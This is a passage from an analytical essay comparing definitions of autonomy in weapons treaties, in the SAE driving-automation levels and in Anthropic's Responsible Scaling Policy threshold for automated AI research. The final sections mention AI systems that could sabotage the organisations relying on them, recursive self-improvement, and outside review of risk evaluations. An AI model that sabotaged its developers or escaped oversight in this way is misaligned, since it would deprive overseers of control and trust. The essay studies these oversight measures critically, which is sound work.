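Defenders of the narrow definitions reply that each was written for a different purpose. This argument works well for the Pentagon, whose directive sets out which projects need senior officials' approval. Its definition can be wide, since an unnecessary review only takes some time. A treaty definition of what armies must give up has to be narrower, or the states that own the weapons won't sign. The argument is weaker for Britain, because ministers took a definition from a doctrine note for military planners and used it to reassure the public, who would have understood the words in their ordinary sense.

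It also isn't a reason for the UN definition to leave out lawful weapons. Of the weapons that met the characterisation, the December 2025 draft prohibited only those that could not comply with the laws of war, or whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit. It set conditions for the rest. A state that uses its Harpies lawfully could have kept them, but would have had to review and test them and limit where they operate. Those conditions are a real burden, but a state that objects to them should challenge the conditions themselves, which everyone can read, rather than try to change the definition.

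### Control instead of the label

Another reply is that the label matters little and the question should be how much control people have. Switzerland said at the talks in 2018 that the important issue is what kind of tasks a weapon performs autonomously. The campaign group Article 36 had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and such control became the main demand of those who want a treaty. A commander is usually said to have it if the weapon behaves predictably, the commander knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the attack, and someone can intervene in time and be held accountable for the result.

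The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the setting. A gun crew with seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate over each shot, and at sea there may be no civilians for miles. The same gun in a city would need much closer supervision. This flexibility is sensible, but it also makes the standard hard to fail.

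Bode and Watts studied what has happened to control in practice. Using public sources such as manufacturers' material, they catalogued 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states have acquired. The catalogue includes munitions from traditional makers (China, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States) and newer ones such as Australia, Poland and Taiwan, as well as munitions well known from recent wars, such as the Harpy, the Switchblade 300 and the Kargu-2. It is not a random sample, so it can't show how common a given feature is among all loitering munitions. Bode and Watts also included case studies of Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

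Bode and Watts found that manufacturers advertise most of the munitions as having a human in the loop, and so could not neatly class them as autonomous weapons. But they concluded that automation already appears to have reduced the quality of operators' control over particular attacks, making it potentially "more nominal than meaningful". An operator may have to judge a target from a small video image that software has already marked, and the munition may have travelled far from where the crew last understood the situation. The munitions have also moved from attacking radars to attacking vehicles and people, sometimes in towns. AI in the modern sense played little part in these changes, and Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3.

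They argue that these practices set a precedent. As armies bought and used the munitions, a lower standard of control came to look acceptable without anyone negotiating it. If this is right, the standard can change while every definition stays the same, and counting which weapons meet a definition won't reveal the change.

Bode and Watts's evidence supports concern about human control better than it supports the claim that control has been "reduced". Public sources describe what a munition can do and how its maker says people use it. These sources seldom show how long an operator looked at the screen or how often one refused a target, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that this limits what anyone can conclude about the quality of control. Comparison with older weapons also gives a mixed result. An operator with a live camera has more control than an artillery crew, who can't call back a shell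 or see what is under it. But a shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, while a Harpy goes wherever it finds a signal. Their report was published with Article 36 and recommends a treaty, but the catalogue is public and anyone can check the entries.

A focus on control doesn't make definitions unnecessary either. Suppose a person must approve each strike with a click, and approves every target the software proposes after two seconds' thought. Under a definition that joins the functions with "and", that click may be enough to exclude the weapon, and a rule about meaningful control that covers only autonomous weapons would then not apply to it. Some delegations raised this objection at the UN. Sari would address it by returning to "select and engage", interpreting "select" broadly, and asking which parts of the job people did before launch and which they left to the machine.

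Software that recommends targets to a headquarters raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that the characterisation then under negotiation would not cover such systems, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include them because the software that picks the target now matters as much as the drone that hits it. Sari's reason for keeping them separate is that they inform a decision and don't apply force, though it may make no difference to the person under the drone whether the software that picked the target was on board.

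The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines wording from both camps. Its most useful part was the list of specific measures that followed: limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, a way to switch the weapon off in time, and no significant change to the mission without a person involved. An inspector could check most of these, but not whether human control is meaningful.

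### What Geneva decided

The phrase on human control was already in dispute by September 2025. That month, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later the experts had a characterisation but had made concessions elsewhere. Hankyoreh 21 (2026), a South Korean weekly, reports that the text no longer included wording on human control and protection. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, likewise says the text defines the weapons but dilutes control over them. In August, the ICRC (2026) had urged delegations not to weaken the characterisation in the July draft, which it called "workable and principled". Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), was disappointed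 by the final report but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November and agreed on November 21 to open a path towards international rules, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an agency report in The New Indian Express. Most states favoured a legally binding agreement, according to the same report, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) explains that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. Whether the eventual rules will be binding is still undecided.

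Much of the vocabulary is still unsettled. Governments have yet to decide how much human involvement is enough and whether weapons already in service will be exempt. They also haven't agreed on what "identify" means, although a weapon must identify targets to fall under the September characterisation. Sari found at least five senses of the word in the talks. In one, identifying a target means judging that the laws of war allow an attack on it. The Harpy can't do that, and probably no other weapon in service can, so the characterisation would probably cover no existing weapon. In another, it means matching a signal to a stored list, which the Harpy has been able to do since the early 1990s.

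## Autonomy in cars and the SAE levels

Most car companies and governments share a detailed vocabulary for driving automation, while the Geneva negotiators on autonomous weapons still lack one for their field. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the vocabulary as a standard called J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, calls J3016 the de facto global standard because the US Department of Transportation uses the levels in its policy on automated vehicles.

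SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition of the standard, advises against the words "autonomous" and "self-driving". It explains that some people use "autonomous" only for cars that can drive anywhere, others use it for every level, and some state laws apply it from roughly Level 3 up. Advertisers and legislators continued to use both words.

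### The six levels

The SAE levels depend on who drives, under what conditions, and who takes over when something goes wrong. The driving task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, and doesn't include choosing the destination.

A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather or one mapped city at low speed. The fallback is the response when a part fails or the car is about to leave those conditions. Somebody must take over the driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as parked on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on.

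| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
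| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could cope |

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway and reaches the scene of a crash, where police are waving traffic onto an exit. At Level 2, the driver should already be watching the road and takes the wheel. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may have been doing something else, but has to respond when the car alerts them. A Level 4 car may prompt its passenger to take over, but if the passenger is asleep, it stops safely on its own.

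A higher SAE level doesn't mean better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, and they are easier to build than a Level 3 car that can handle open roads and bad weather.

### The maker assigns the level

SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". In its view, no practical set of tests could establish a feature's level, so the level describes what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what the manufacturer tells the user to do.

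Two cars can cross a city without anyone touching the wheel and look the same to a bystander, even though one has a Level 2 feature and the other a Level 4 feature. The maker of the Level 2 feature instructs its customer to watch the road throughout and be ready to step in, so the customer is still the driver. The Level 4 feature is designed to handle every failure by itself within the city, which makes the person in the front seat a passenger.

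A car's driving record doesn't change its SAE level. A prototype with a Level 4 design is Level 4 even if its test driver has to grab the wheel every ten miles, and a Level 2 feature is still Level 2 after a thousand miles without help. Similarly, someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over.

There is a good reason for this, though it sounds perverse. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles, 99.9 percent of ten-mile trips will go without one, but a person who drives 10,000 miles a year should expect about one a year. A smooth trip is therefore almost no evidence about whether that person needs to keep watching. The drawback is that the company that sells the car also decides which rules come with the label.

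### What changed in four editions

The first edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) gave detailed definitions only for the top three levels. The SAE committee took most of its scheme from the German Federal Highway Research Institute and added Level 5.

SAE International's 2016 edition defined all six levels in detail. It kept the original names, numbers and functional distinctions, and mostly replaced the vague term "driving mode" with "operational design domain". It also listed "driverless" among the words to avoid. SAE International's 2018 edition instead defined "driverless operation". It also prohibited fractional levels such as 2.5 and stated that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. Under this edition, a system designed for Level 4 is still Level 4, not Level 2, when a test driver supervises it.

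The 2021 edition, written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguished between driving a car remotely and sending it instructions. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, gave SAE International's magazine the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. She said the car is Level 3 if somebody in an operations centre steers it round with a joystick, but Level 4 if that person sends an instruction and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. The distinction, she said, mattered particularly to companies working on driverless cars for limited urban areas.

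One criterion for Level 5, the top level, did become easier to meet over the years. In 2016, the example of a Level 5 vehicle could use all roads that a human driver can navigate. The 2018 example covered all mapped roads in the United States, and a new passage explained that a car confined to one country for legal or business reasons could still be Level 5. The 2021 definition requires a car to be able to drive anywhere within its "region of the world", because the committee thought the literal requirement might be impossible to achieve. The change is sensible, since legal limits on where people can drive don't make them less competent drivers. Nobody seems to have been close enough to Level 5 to benefit from it.

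The committee also gave misunderstanding as a reason for the revisions. The 2018 and 2021 editions both refer to "frequently misunderstood concepts", and Wendling mentioned North American jargon that confused readers elsewhere. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated-driving graphic* (2019) attributed the redrawing of its consumer chart to an industry getting closer to producing automated vehicles in volume. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, describe the revisions as learning by the field, which began with technical terms and later expanded to human roles, fleet operations and remote assistance centres.

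SAE published that account of its own standard, so it was likely to be favourable, but the texts mostly support it. The division of work between person and machine at each level has hardly changed since 2016, while driverless taxis have gone from prototypes to a commercial service. The major disputes have been about how to classify particular cars.

The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* still appears to be current. ISO/SAE has marked it for revision, and its project listing shows that work on a successor began in August 2023. SAE issued a separate taxonomy for trucks and buses in April 2025.

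### Level 2+

Many companies sell features as "Level 2+", a level that isn't in the standard. The term has no agreed meaning, but it usually refers to a Level 2 system that does more than keep its lane and its distance, perhaps by changing lanes, following a route or letting drivers take their hands off the wheel. In *SAE J3016 Fifty shades of gray from L2 to L3* (MacRae and Khan, 2023), the analyst Owen Chen says that outside China it means hands-off driving. In China, where the rules didn't allow hands-off driving at Level 2, it meant following a route with hands on the wheel.

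Another analyst, Jeremy Carlson, attributes the popularity of Level 2+ to the handover problem. A Level 3 car has to give control back to a person who may have stopped paying attention, often when traffic is at its most complicated, and research on drivers suggests that no reasonable warning time is long enough. Liability was also unsettled in most countries, and some carmakers told the analysts that they had Level 3 systems ready for speeds up to 130 km/h but wouldn't sell them until regulators settled it. Carlson's firm, S&P Global Mobility, forecast that Level 2+ would have 15 times the share of Level 3 by the end of the decade.

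So a company may have a car that can nearly drive itself and still keep the driver responsible. Huawei's Yu Chengdong used the most extreme fractional level when he promised an "L2.9999" experience.

Wendling replied, "There is no such thing as Level 2-Plus". The person in the seat either has to watch the road or doesn't, and somebody has to watch a car that drives itself except when it makes mistakes. She is right about the driver's duty, but buyers also want to know how much the car can do. A fifteen-year-old lane-keeping system with cruise control and a car that crosses Shenzhen by itself can both be Level 2. The "+" gives buyers a little information about that difference, but it may also suggest that they can pay slightly less attention to the road.

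### Uber's sixteen cars

On December 14, 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos that drove themselves with an employee behind the wheel. It announced them to customers as self-driving Ubers. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles, and Uber hadn't applied for one, although about 20 other companies had.

Uber argued that its cars weren't autonomous vehicles. State law defined autonomous technology as technology able to drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, said that the cars weren't ready to drive without a person monitoring them, and were therefore legally no different from a Tesla on Autopilot.

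The wording partly supported Uber, because a car that needs monitoring can't yet drive without it. But the state's testing rules at the time required a trained test driver in every car, so if having a monitor exempted a car from the law, nobody would have needed a permit. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Uber on the first day to stop until it had a permit, and a week later revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, then got the California permit in March 2017.

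SAE's September 2016 edition already based a car's level on its design intent, which counted against Uber, but it didn't discuss test cars. The June 2018 edition did, and called it "incorrect" to classify such a car as Level 2. Three months earlier, one of Uber's test cars had killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. The 2018 edition doesn't mention Uber, and the committee may have had other misunderstandings in mind.

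### What Tesla told California

Tesla began selling a package called "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016. In October 2020 it gave some customers a trial version that could steer through city streets, stop at lights and make turns. The DMV asked whether this made the cars autonomous.

Tesla answered in letters that became public in 2021. In November 2020 its lawyer wrote that the city-driving feature was Level 2 and would still be Level 2 in its final release. He listed things the feature might fail to recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. In a second letter, in December, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving made its cars autonomous. California's testing rules applied only to autonomous vehicles, so Tesla, unlike companies with test fleets, didn't have to report how often drivers of the trial version had to take over.

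At about this time, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was telling investors that he expected the cars to drive themselves more reliably than a person within the year. In a memo of a March 2021 meeting, DMV staff recorded a Tesla engineer's view that a Musk tweet on the subject "does not match engineering reality".

Tesla's letters probably described the 2020 feature more accurately than its advertising did, since a feature that can miss an ambulance needs a driver. But design intent complicates the case. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety engineer, argued in 2022 that the trial version was a test of a Level 4 feature, with customers as the test drivers. They applied the 2018 passage on test cars to Tesla's public statements about where the software was heading. Tesla could reply that the passage concerns the product a maker intends to sell, and that Tesla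 had told the DMV this product would need a driver. Both readings are reasonable, because the standard has no rule for cases where a maker describes its intent differently to different people. In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether the feature fell under the testing rules.

In July 2022 the state's DMV also accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and with a statement on its website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A separate state law, in force since 2023, prohibits makers and dealers from naming or describing a "partial driving automation" feature (the standard's term for Level 2) in a way that suggests the car is autonomous.

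After a hearing in 2025, an administrative judge found that Tesla's marketing had broken the law and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but held back the penalty to give Tesla time to correct its marketing. Tesla had already renamed the more advanced feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla sued to overturn the finding.

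The case lasted three and a half years, during which the software changed more than the words used to describe it. It ended with a name change and no suspension.

### Crash reports and a pay award

The level also affects what the public learns about crashes. Since June 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes in which driving automation was in use up to 30 seconds beforehand. The order separates Level 2 features from "automated driving systems", the standard's name for Levels 3 to 5, and requires more reporting for the second group. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, if a crash leaves a car needing a tow but hurts nobody and sets off no airbag, companies must report it for an automated driving system but not for a Level 2 feature.

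There is a reasonable case for the difference in reporting rules, since the driver is responsible at Level 2 and carmakers often don't hear about minor crashes in their customers' cars. But the difference gives companies a reason to choose the lower label, and it makes the two sets of figures useless for comparing safety, because a fleet that reports every minor crash will look worse than one that reports only injuries.

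Tesla's pay award for Musk, which shareholders approved in November 2025, uses a looser definition than any of the regulators'. One of its goals is ten million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, which Tesla's securities filing defines as an advanced driving system, whatever its marketing name, that provides "autonomous or similar functionality" under specified driving conditions. The words "or similar" appear to let a supervised feature count. If so, Musk could meet the goal with software that Tesla classifies as Level 2.

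Defining the goal by subscriptions isn't necessarily deceptive. Subscriptions measure whether customers will pay, which shareholders care about, and the award has a separate goal of a million robotaxis in commercial operation. But someone who read only the goal's name would expect a car that drives itself.

| Company | To customers or investors | To regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2016 | Self-driving cars | Not autonomous, because a person monitors them |
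| Tesla, 2020 | Full Self-Driving Capability | Level 2, not autonomous |
| Tesla, 2025 | "Autonomous or similar" is enough for the pay goal | Customers' cars are Level 2 |

In each row, the company claims more autonomy to the people who pay and less to the people who impose duties, as the incentives would suggest. But the three rows cover only two companies and were picked because they became disputes, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, did the opposite. It applied for the permits, and in 2021 it stopped calling its cars "self-driving" because it thought others were misusing the term.

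### Driverless taxis

Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public in October 2020. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, Božović (August 2026) assumes that the cars are Level 4 and asks what Level 5 would require.

Waymo's cars stay at Level 4 because they drive only in areas and conditions that the company has prepared for. The classification also depends on the 2021 rule about remote help. In an unclear situation, a car can send a query to a person in an operations centre, and Waymo says that this person gives advice while the car keeps driving itself. According to Wendling, the same car would be Level 3 if staff at the centre routinely steered it. A passenger couldn't tell whether the staff were advising or steering, so outsiders have to rely on the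 company's description or on a regulator with access to its records.

Tesla's taxis show how much a label can depend on place. In June 2025, Tesla started a service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides without one. It reports crashes there to NHTSA as crashes involving an automated driving system. In the San Francisco area, where it lacked the permits for driverless service, it put a driver behind the wheel and used the supervised version of its software. Customers' own cars, running closely related software, remained Level 2. The standard allows these different labels because the person's role differs in each case, so no single level applies to all Teslas.

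### Protected words in Britain and China

Britain and China have both tried to control the advertising more directly. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and makes it an offence to use them in marketing for anything else. A second offence covers marketing likely to confuse people about whether a car needs monitoring, even if it avoids the reserved terms. In 2025 the government consulted on a list of terms that included "self-driving" and "driverless", and planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

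The Act sets its own test instead of using SAE's levels. A vehicle qualifies if its maker designed it to travel without a person controlling or monitoring it, and if it can do so safely and legally. The first condition resembles SAE's design intent, while the second concerns performance, which the government judges. A company could still avoid the regime by telling drivers to watch the road, but it would then lose the right to call the car self-driving. In California, by contrast, Tesla used the name "Full Self-Driving" for years while subject to the duties of Level 2.

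China acted faster and more bluntly than Britain. In March 2025 three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The following month the industry ministry called in about 60 representatives of carmakers and their suppliers. According to press accounts, it told them to stop advertising "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" and to say "combined assisted driving" instead, which is close to the name of Level 2 in China's own standard. That standard has six levels much like SAE's, and China used it to police advertising, whereas Britain wrote a new test.

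China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the ministry released a mandatory national standard on the safety of autonomous driving systems. A mandatory safety standard imposes requirements on the systems it covers, whereas J3016 explicitly imposes none on the systems it names.

A company forbidden to use the term "self-driving" can still call its feature "Navigate" or "Pilot" and show a video of somebody with folded hands. Britain's second offence seems better suited to such marketing than a list of banned terms, though a court will have to decide what confuses people.

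### The committee and its critics

Wendling defends J3016 modestly, calling the levels a convention that "could be other than it is" but is comprehensive and coherent. She also observes that people couldn't have these arguments without its language. The carmakers' American trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), also considers it useful, calling it a "critical foundational document for the industry" in a letter to the task force's chair, who worked at Toyota.

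Critics mainly object to the step from Level 2 to Level 3. MacRae and Khan write in their report that the standard is vague about what a person may do while a Level 3 car drives, how long the handover may take, and what counts as a failed one. Mercedes-Benz, for example, accepted responsibility if its Level 3 system failed but not if the driver failed in their "duty of care", and the standard doesn't explain how to distinguish the two. Another analyst, Daokuan Lu, thinks the levels are nearly irrelevant to developing driver assistance, because a driver's attention has more than a few fixed states. He prefers a scheme from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, which classifies systems by whether the driver's eyes must be on the road and hands on the wheel, and whether there is a driver at all.

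Some of this criticism is unfair. The 2021 edition clearly states that the person in a Level 3 car needn't supervise it but must respond to its requests to intervene. It specifies "sufficient time" to respond rather than a number of seconds, but a document that covers everything from parking to motorways probably couldn't set a single number. Mobileye's categories are easier for a driver to understand, but a company would still have to say which one its car belongs to.

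Carlson answers the critics by saying that J3016 was never meant to be regulation. The text does present J3016 as descriptive and technical, not legal. But it also lists "answering questions of scope" for laws and regulations among its purposes, so the committee can't treat its legal use as an accident.

The standard's more serious weakness is how it handles false labels. Wendling trusted liability and competitors to stop a company from selling a Level 2 feature as Level 3, and they may well do so, since the company would be inviting drivers to look away from the road. Neither does much to stop a company from labeling its feature too low, because its customers stay responsible for crashes and its rivals may also be labeling theirs too low. California could stop Uber because the state had its own statute and officials to interpret it. If the law had simply adopted the manufacturer's chosen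 level, the decision would have been left to Uber.

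## Automated AI research in Anthropic's safety policy, version by version

Anthropic decides whether its own models have crossed the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, just as carmakers assign their own SAE levels. The threshold for automated AI research counts as met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. But both conditions concern events that leave evidence, so an outsider with enough access can check Anthropic's decision, as METR has done twice.

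Five of the eight revisions that Anthropic made between September 2023 and July 2026 changed this threshold or the one that came before it.

### From copying itself to doing research

The first version of the policy judged autonomy by whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. A model that showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", defined as succeeding at half of a list of test tasks, would need the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

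In October 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" in version 2.0. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer require those safeguards to be in force. According to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic chose the original trigger as a stopgap while it was working out what the dangers were, and had since concluded that self-replication at the level it first had in mind didn't call for ASL-3.

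Anthropic could plausibly have learned this in a year. A model that copies itself in a laboratory, where nobody tries to stop it, may still be far from surviving on the internet while its developers try to find it. No Anthropic model had met the old trigger, so the change didn't exempt any existing model.

Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI research, because a model that speeds up AI development could produce advances faster than anyone can evaluate them. A model would meet the threshold if it could either do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods that get more out of the same chips.

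In March 2025, version 2.1 made these separate levels, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, each with its own safeguards. The split was sensible because a company might automate its junior researchers years before its overall progress doubled. Version 2.1 also quantified the higher level, which meant fitting two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. It estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year over that period, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year, observed or projected.

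### Sixteen employees

By the end of 2025, Anthropic's tests for the lower level were becoming less useful. According to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, Anthropic wrote in its published test report for Claude Opus 4.5 that all of its AI research evaluations were close to saturation, meaning models scored too near the top for the tests to distinguish them. For the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

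METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an L4, an entry-level researcher, within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered estimates as far apart as 45 percent and one in a thousand.

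Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer. Anthropic wrote to them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct this.

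Even if nobody applied any pressure, the follow-ups are a problem because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, so any changed answers could only move the total toward less risk. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that staff felt strongly pushed. It was more concerned about how wide a range the lowest answer covered, and about relying on self-reports at all, since its own trials with programmers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work. It also noted that the survey's title mentioned ASL-4, and that the key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

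METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 wasn't close to automating research. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a scientific field. So the company was probably right, for reasons that its survey did little to support. (METR was working under a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing.)

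METR objected to the argument as well as the survey, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, the work would not be fully automated, but progress might still speed up enormously.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic published its hedged determination that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite, followed two weeks later. Its standard for AI research was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", as Anthropic quotes it.

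The third edition has no entry-level test. It says it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding duties, a description that fits AI R&D-4.

Anthropic was doing much of the work that the AI R&D-4 threshold required without conceding that its model had reached it, so the practical loss was smaller than the timing makes it seem. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to identify the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. By the time it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a report on sabotage risks for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 along with the February determination.

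### Nine times nine

The February wording could be read in two ways. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that AI would have to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. It illustrates the difference with an example.

Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and find methods that get three times as much out of it. Effective computing power then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting those two years of growth into one, so effective computing power would have to grow about 81-fold in a single year, rather than 18-fold.

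More productive researchers can't by themselves make the supply of chips grow faster. If computing power still triples, better methods have to provide the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of discoveries (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra's rule is that the labour needed rises with the square of the pace of discovery, so tripling that pace would take nine times as much labour.

Under the same rule, doubling researchers' output would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast as normal. Discoveries would come √2, or about 1.4, times as fast, and effective computing power would grow about 14-fold in the year instead of 9-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a somewhat more generous model, in which researchers who work four times as fast make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. The simple rule gives 1.5 for the same speedup, so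 progress falls short of doubling in both cases.

On the productivity reading, by contrast, Anthropic might have met the threshold before it published the wording. In the thread that wunan quoted, heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median speed-up of 2x and an average above 3x. A reply to wunan pointed out that people tend to overrate such gains, and Redwood Research's best guess even for the later Mythos model was only about 1.55x. But in July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's figure that contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. In every economic model Kwa tried, researchers' output more than doubled if the code was as good as before, though others at METR disagreed.

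Anthropic chose the more natural reading, since the February text referred to AI progress and never mentioned productivity. That reading was also the harder one to meet. The company said on its website that the April edits did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the document's change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to make the threshold "better reflect our underlying intent".

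One of those changes is to the baseline for measuring progress. The February text used a fixed period, 2018 to 2024, while the April text uses the rate the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". People who disagree about what happened between 2018 and 2024 can consult the same records. How fast Anthropic would be moving now without AI's help is hypothetical, and Anthropic has most of the data needed to estimate it.

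Under version 3.1, a model also reaches the threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times their cost. The standard of comparison is now the whole research staff instead of a junior researcher. If models could do the work of all but ten people, the company would not meet this condition, though by then it would almost certainly have met the acceleration test.

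### The July revision

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and added two requirements to the acceleration test. Progress must now be double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has observed without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. The test now requires that a continued trend "seems likely to lead" to even greater acceleration, whereas the April text required only that it "could lead" to it. The words "observe or expect", which became important in November, had been in the text since at least April.

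An invented case illustrates Anthropic's reason for the change. If useful ideas became so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, and AI made up the difference, progress would continue at the old pace. Under the April test, this would count as AI doubling the rate, because progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed in such a case, since one could well expect progress to stay steady instead of speeding up. The company wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an increasing rate, but adds that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

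This is a good reason if the threshold is meant to guard against runaway acceleration, but it is less convincing to someone who worries about dependence. In the invented case, AI is responsible for half the pace of the company's research, and fewer people may understand how the next model was developed. The policy addresses this danger in a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, but after July the research threshold no longer covers it.

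The timing is awkward for Anthropic because its next risk report covered its models as of July 15, one week after the new test came into force.

### What the public read in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in mid-August, lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous edition. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on it, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems.

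The public report put the acceleration below a factor of two, but left out the uncertainty expressed in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Mowshowitz makes a more general complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that at several points the company in effect concedes an objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had the power to request an outside review and hadn't used it. METR had in fact begun examining the research section on August 12.

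### METR's estimate

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

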